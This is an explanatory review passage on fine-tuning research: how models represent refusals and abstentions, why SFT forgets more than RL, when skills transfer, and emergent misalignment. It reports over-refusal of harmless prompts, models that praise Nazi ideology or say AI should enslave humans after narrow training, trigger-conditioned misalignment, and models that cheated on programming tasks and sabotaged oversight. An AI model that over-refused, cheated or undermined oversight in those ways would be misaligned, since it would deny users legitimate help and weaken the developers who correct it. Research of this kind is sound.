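### Abstentions and refusals inside the model

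"I can't help with that" can express either ignorance or a refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) examined whether models produce these two kinds of response in the same way in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, when asked how to find someone's phone number, a model should abstain if the person is fictional and refuse if the person is a real, sensitive target. Each of these two prompts has a harmless, answerable counterpart.

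The team subtracted the average activations on answerable prompts from the average activations on prompts the model should decline. This gave one direction for abstentions and another for refusals. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 (unrelated directions would have a similarity of 0).

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction. They define the common direction as the midpoint of the two, so this figure follows from the cosine similarity and adds no new evidence. Even two unrelated directions would give 0.71.

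Son and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate refusals from their answerable counterparts. The classifier could separate abstentions from their answerable counterparts too, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on abstentions was only 58% to 63% accurate on refusals, not much better than chance. The activations specific to each kind of response diverged mainly in the last layers, where abstentions were associated with words about availability and refusals with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

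The prompts limit how far this applies to abstention in general. Most of the "unknown" questions concern fictional or unverifiable things, which no model could know, whereas abstention data depend on what a particular model does not know. Many of the prompts also involve sensitive subjects such as fraud and private data, so some abstentions may partly be refusals.

### Which kind of declining to teach first

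Son and colleagues studied models trained for both behaviours by fine-tuning three models on abstention data and safety data, in each order. The safety data also train the model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and training | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | TriviaQA questions answered correctly | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
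| Abstention, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then abstention | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Abstention, then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 18.2% |
| Safety, then abstention | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| Abstention, then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 32.4% |
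| Safety, then abstention | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 84.2% |

Teaching safety first gave worse results on every measure in the table for all three models. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model less willing to respond in general, before abstention training can teach it to be selective. They didn't test this explanation.

Their other results suggest that the last stage of training also matters. Llama refused 59.6% of the harmless look-alikes after abstention training alone and 12.4% after safety training alone. When it had both, the rate was close to 12.4% if safety training came last and above 59.6% if abstention training came last. Qwen showed the same pattern, but Gemma didn't. Abstention training alone also reduced Llama's mathematics score to 42.3%, and safety training afterwards restored it. Ending with examples of harmless prompts that the model should answer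 may therefore undo some of the excessive caution that abstention training causes.

Some of the apparent loss of ability from safety-first training is abstention. On TriviaQA, Llama declined 49.5% of the questions when safety training came first and 30.5% when it came second, but it was right on about 83% of the questions it answered with either order. Safety-first training scores higher on this test only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4.1 times the credit for a right one. Abstention doesn't explain the whole difference for Qwen and Gemma, because their accuracy on the questions they answered was lower with safety first (73% against 79% for Qwen, and 79% against 88% for Gemma).

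## Effects on prompts outside the training set

A model trained on chemistry questions may lose an ability it had before, such as writing code. What it learns may transfer to related problems, such as physics questions. Its character may also change, so that it gives callous advice to someone who asks about money. These effects can occur together because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A test for one effect can miss the others.

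### Forgetting at the same level of new skill

A model that trains for longer usually learns more and forgets more, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run shows little. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) instead compares SFT with RL at equal accuracy on the new task. The comparison uses the models with the best trade-offs between new and old skills, selected from dozens trained with each method under different settings.

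| New task | Model | Source of the SFT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | DeepSeek R1, correct answers only |
| Chemistry questions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPT-4o, correct answers only |
| Using software tools | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The ToolAlpaca dataset |
| Picking up a can (simulated robot) | OpenVLA 7B | Successful attempts by another robot model |

The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Six benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and programming measured forgetting in the language models, and tasks of opening and closing drawers measured it in the robot.

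RL raised accuracy on the new tasks while scores on old skills stayed nearly the same. SFT reached similar accuracy but lost old skills. The loss was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a lot of forgetting. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old skills at first, then lost them quickly as it approached its highest accuracy. In repeats of the chemistry SFT runs, larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but faced the same trade-off.

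### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The team needed far more training runs to find out what determines forgetting than they could do with language models, so they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network has to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The team first trained the network on both this task and classifying pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

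The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, with the original model first:

average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over the new task's prompts

A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Other measures of change did worse.

| Measure of change in the toy network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
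| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in parameters | 0.34 to 0.58 |

For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

Developers could use this measure during training without testing every old skill, because it needs only prompts from the new task. The correlation is weaker evidence about causes, since KL divergence and forgetting would both tend to grow during a run even if neither caused the other. The shared curve for SFT and RL runs is stronger evidence. Runs with two different sets of SFT labels also fell on that curve, although one set gave a better trade-off than the other.

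The team also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a few parameters. They traced the apparent sparsity to training with 16-bit numbers, which rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, RL performed identically and its updates were no longer sparse.

### SFT answers chosen to stay close to the original model

If KL divergence matters more than the training method, a model should forget little during SFT when the training answers are close to what it would already produce. The digit task makes this easy to test because many different sets of labels are entirely correct.

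Suppose that, for an even digit, the original network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Training it on any set of labels in the table would make it right every time. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms, with the trained model as the first argument.

| SFT labels for even digits | KL divergence from the original network |
|---|---|
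| Always 0 | 1.83 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.14 |
| All five even digits, equally often | 0.22 |

Shenfeld and colleagues used the first two patterns as ordinary SFT data. For each image, they then calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the original network's and drew "oracle" labels from it. In the example, these would be the labels in the last row. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL.

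This is the strongest evidence in the paper that RL has no special protection against forgetting, since SFT did better once it had the right data. But the calculation depends on listing all ten possible labels, and nobody can list every correct answer to a chemistry question. The team also used SFT to train a model on answers from another model that had already been through RL, and the new model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. That confirms that the data is important, though the method saves developers little work if they have to run RL first.

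### On-policy answers or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, and training lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
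|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is the version of RL that amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO is a preference method related to DPO. Here it raised the probability of the SFT answers relative to wrong answers from an external model.

1–0 REINFORCE had nearly the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO's was similar to SFT's. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO, also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than the other two. On this task, the difference came from the source of the answers rather than the use of negative examples. The test used one small model and one subject, so negative examples could still matter for other models or subjects.

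*RL's Razor* also includes a theorem about why on-policy training stays close to the starting policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the proof splits each step of RL into two:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current policy's distribution and rescale the rest to sum to 1.
2. Fit the policy to the result.

Under certain assumptions, repeating these steps leads, even without a KL penalty, to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that are always correct, as measured by KL(trained ‖ starting).

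The assumptions are demanding. There must be finitely many answers, and the available policies must form an exponential family (roughly, a set in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term). At least one available policy must always be right, and the fitting errors must have a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability, so no policy can always be right unless there are no wrong answers. Strictly, the result can therefore hold only as a limit.

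An ordinary gradient step also completes only part of the fitting and, as shown earlier, favours correct answers that are already common. The theorem is a good reason to expect RL to stay fairly close to its starting point, but an actual run may not end at the closest solution.

### Selective updates as another explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but explain it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text, on seven tasks in sequence.

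| Result after all seven tasks | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the seven tasks | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Average fall from each task's best score | 10.4 points | 2.3 points |
| ScienceQA (90.5% before training) | 76.1% | 93.0% |
| PathVQA, medical images (21.8% before) | 62.2% | 41.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, a general test (47.5% before) | 30.6% | 48.3% |

The comparison is less even than the one in *RL's Razor*. GRPO learned about half as much as SFT on the medical images, so there was less new learning to interfere with old abilities. SFT also used ten times GRPO's learning rate, and GRPO had a KL penalty. Removing the penalty hardly changed the average accuracy, but training became unstable and had to be restarted several times. Another RL method, ReMax, fell to 35.4% on MMLU-Pro, so RL by itself doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities.

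Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's selective updates. GRPO makes no update when all answers in a group have the same reward. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the supplied answer, even on problems far beyond its current ability. These large changes may damage other skills. They say this explanation is based on experiments and has not been proven.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe the same paper as crediting negative examples, an explanation their four-way test contradicts. But the June 2026 version credits selective updates, which the test doesn't rule out because 1–0 REINFORCE also makes no update when every sampled answer is wrong. The two explanations may describe the same mechanism, since a model that trains on its own answers can learn only from problems it sometimes solves.

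Lai and colleagues also removed problems that the model hadn't solved in a few attempts, which left about half of the data. The average fall grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points, still much less than with SFT. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that such problems mostly add noise, because removing them should then reduce forgetting or leave it unchanged.

### Keeping SFT close to the base model

Developers can apply these findings without switching to RL by running SFT on the model's own correct answers, adding a KL penalty, or replaying old examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that a KL penalty could prevent most of the forgetting caused by new facts. When Lai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks, SFT's average drop shrank from 4.4 to 2.8 points with a quarter of the data replayed, compared with a drop of 0.4 points for GRPO without replay.

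DFT changes the loss instead of the data, weighting each token's loss by the token's probability. This makes updates on unlikely tokens small, which should keep the model closer to its starting point early in training.

It doesn't guarantee that the model ends there, however. If the weight π is a constant when differentiating, the gradient is π∇ln π, which equals ∇π. DFT therefore climbs the average probability of the supplied tokens instead of their average log-probability. In the earlier example where 70% of the supplied answers give 42 and 30% give 43, the quantity it climbs is

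0.7 × π(42) + 0.3 × π(43)

which is highest when the model always answers 42, not when it matches the data as in ordinary SFT. DFT can thus remove occasional mistakes from the data, but it can also remove a less common correct wording that the base model used to write.

### Transfer to new rules and new images

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks to test whether a model can apply a new skill elsewhere, which is different from keeping an old one. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the rule in use.

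The team began with SFT on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. They gave the model text descriptions in some versions and images in others. They also tested the effect of changes in appearance, for example by training the model on black cards and testing it on red ones.

| Test outside the training conditions | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
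|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model learned to answer only in compass words, not because it lost the ability to tell directions. Every supplied answer used compass words, so the SFT loss made them very likely and all other words unlikely. A model could fit this data perfectly while ignoring the stated rule. RL didn't reward reading the rule either, since the training prompts contained only one, but it presumably disrupted the model's existing ability to follow instructions less than SFT did.

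RL's gains on the card rules were small and depended on training the model to revise its answer after feedback from a verifier. With ten rounds of verification, accuracy under the new card values rose by 5.99 points, but with one round it rose by only 0.48. SFT also had to come first. When Chu and colleagues ran RL directly on the base model, the model wrote long, disorganised answers from which the software couldn't extract a result to reward. RL also failed to restore performance on new rules when the model had already had too much SFT.

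### When SFT transfers

Later work suggests that the contrast depends heavily on the SFT data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap in models that process images. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in more detail the effects of how long training lasts, what the answers contain, and how capable the base model is.

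They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on up to 20,480 mathematics problems, using long reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and keeping only responses with correct answers. After a single pass, as in some earlier studies, they found the usual pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. With eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's.

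The team then compared different ways of using 640 training steps. The runs in the two middle rows of the table used the same total amount of training data, counting repeats.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| About 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
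| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| About 20,000 examples, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Repeating a small set worked better than going once through a large one, which seems surprising because repetition usually encourages memorisation. One possible explanation is that the model may have copied the appearance of careful reasoning before it learned to use it. Early in training, its answers were very long and kept exploring unproductive approaches, while later answers were shorter and more accurate. Repetition eventually did harm, as scores fell in most subjects, including mathematics, after 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate.

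The content of the answers also mattered. The next table shows results for the same base model after eight passes through other datasets of about 20,000 examples.

| Supplied answers | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problems, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Same problems, short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

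The human-written solutions varied in quality, and some left out steps. Training on them nearly halved the programming score. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier studies of SFT, including some that proposed new ways to weight the loss, often used this kind of data. Those studies may have attributed to the loss a problem that came partly from the data.

Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, much like Chu and colleagues' card game. SFT on the card game made the model worse when the rules changed even slightly, but SFT on Countdown nearly tripled the score on competition mathematics. The experiments used different models, tests and training lengths, but their training answers also differed. The Countdown answers included failed attempts, corrections and checks, which are useful in almost any hard problem.

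The base model has to be capable enough to benefit from this training. With the main dataset, gains shrank as the models got smaller, and Qwen3-1.7B's scores rose little or fell on every test. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker, and training on the Countdown game raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. This suggests that some of the apparent transfer is selection of abilities the model already has. Qwen3-14B may already have been able to reason at length about mathematics, and training on the game may have made it do so more often.

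Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same model and problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results elsewhere were mixed. They don't claim SFT is generally better, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends on the reward design. SFT also had a stronger model's solutions to learn from, while GRPO had only the final answers.

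Transfer can also make models less safe. After SFT on the long mathematical reasoning, the models gave harmful answers to many more dangerous requests, although nothing in the data concerned safety. Training on the same problems without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. The model trained on long reasoning justified helping in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, for instance by deciding that the request was educational, compared with 31.0% for the model trained without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and now treated its own refusal as one.

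### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's character much more. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each supplied answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

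The model also changed on prompts unrelated to code. When the team asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, another language model judged about 20% of its answers to be misaligned. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1.

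The effect differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models the team trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't become broadly misaligned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After SFT on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

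Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with RL by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in four subjects. The model became increasingly misaligned, although it never saw an example of bad advice written by anyone else. On-policy training therefore doesn't prevent a change of character when the reward favours wrong answers. Since a reward is a number and contains much less information than a written answer, they suggest that the model already had a general representation of misaligned behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

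Versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned under RL than the ordinary version did, but safety training made no clear difference in GPT-4o under SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL than in SFT, because the model itself has to produce the answers that RL reinforces.

Most of these experiments are artificial, because developers don't usually reward bad advice and language models wrote most of the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested wrong answers written by people and found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, though they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The effect is easy to reverse. SFT on 200 good examples removed the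 misalignment caused by insecure code.

### Why a narrow change spreads

Betley and colleagues first suspected that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer. An assistant that inserts a security flaw without telling the user seems malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give bad advice about other things. This would explain why training on the same code has a different effect when the user has asked for it.

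Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into about 2.1 million features, and identified those that had become more active after training on wrong answers. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it in the misaligned models made them less so. The RL-trained models' written reasoning sometimes included references to such a character, for instance a "bad boy" persona.

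These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour. They don't fully explain why training on flawed code strengthens the feature, since the model could in principle learn to write flawed code and change nothing else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other prompts. A general change of character may be easier for gradient descent to reach than a narrow solution.

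A less psychological explanation is that a training step affects another prompt more when the same parameters control the model's answers to both. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations in fairly similar directions for the training prompts and the test prompts. They could also predict alignment scores on individual questions from the model's activations before the narrow training. This helps explain why some questions bring out misalignment more than others, but overlap alone doesn't explain why the new answers are malicious rather than just insecure or wrong.

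The explanations are compatible. Apparent intent may determine which data cause the problem, the persona feature may be part of what changes inside the model, and shared parameters may determine how far the change spreads. The evidence does rule out the explanation that misalignment is solely a side effect of earlier safety training, because Betley and colleagues produced it in a base model and Wang and colleagues in models without safety training.

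### How the framing of the prompt alters the result

The format of a question affects how often misalignment appears. When Betley and colleagues asked models trained on insecure code to reply as a Python string, the models gave more misaligned answers, even those that had seemed aligned under the original format. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences contained many numbers such as 666. Misalignment was most common when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts.

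The framing of the training prompts can matter even more. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data didn't show similar misalignment on the standard questions.

The SFT gradient suggests one reason. Suppose a model gives the first token of an insecure line of code a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request, but 0.60 when the user asks for insecure code. The gradient on that token's logit is −0.95 in the first case and −0.40 in the second. If the prompt already makes insecure code likely, training has less to change, and the model can fit the data without acting as a malicious assistant.

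However, the framing may hide the problem instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the data appeared aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when the test prompt included a similar educational framing. Models trained on secure code stayed almost entirely aligned with or without the framing, so the framing alone didn't cause the bad answers. GPT-4o didn't show the same clear pattern.

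*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained with the educational framing wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without it. After training, a short instruction saying that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class also led to misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The instruction didn't ask for anything malicious, and it hadn't led to any misaligned answers before training.

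Betley and colleagues also made a model that was misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. An educational framing may work as an accidental trigger of this kind. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary questions could conclude that the training was harmless, even though the model behaves differently when a teacher mentions a cybersecurity class.
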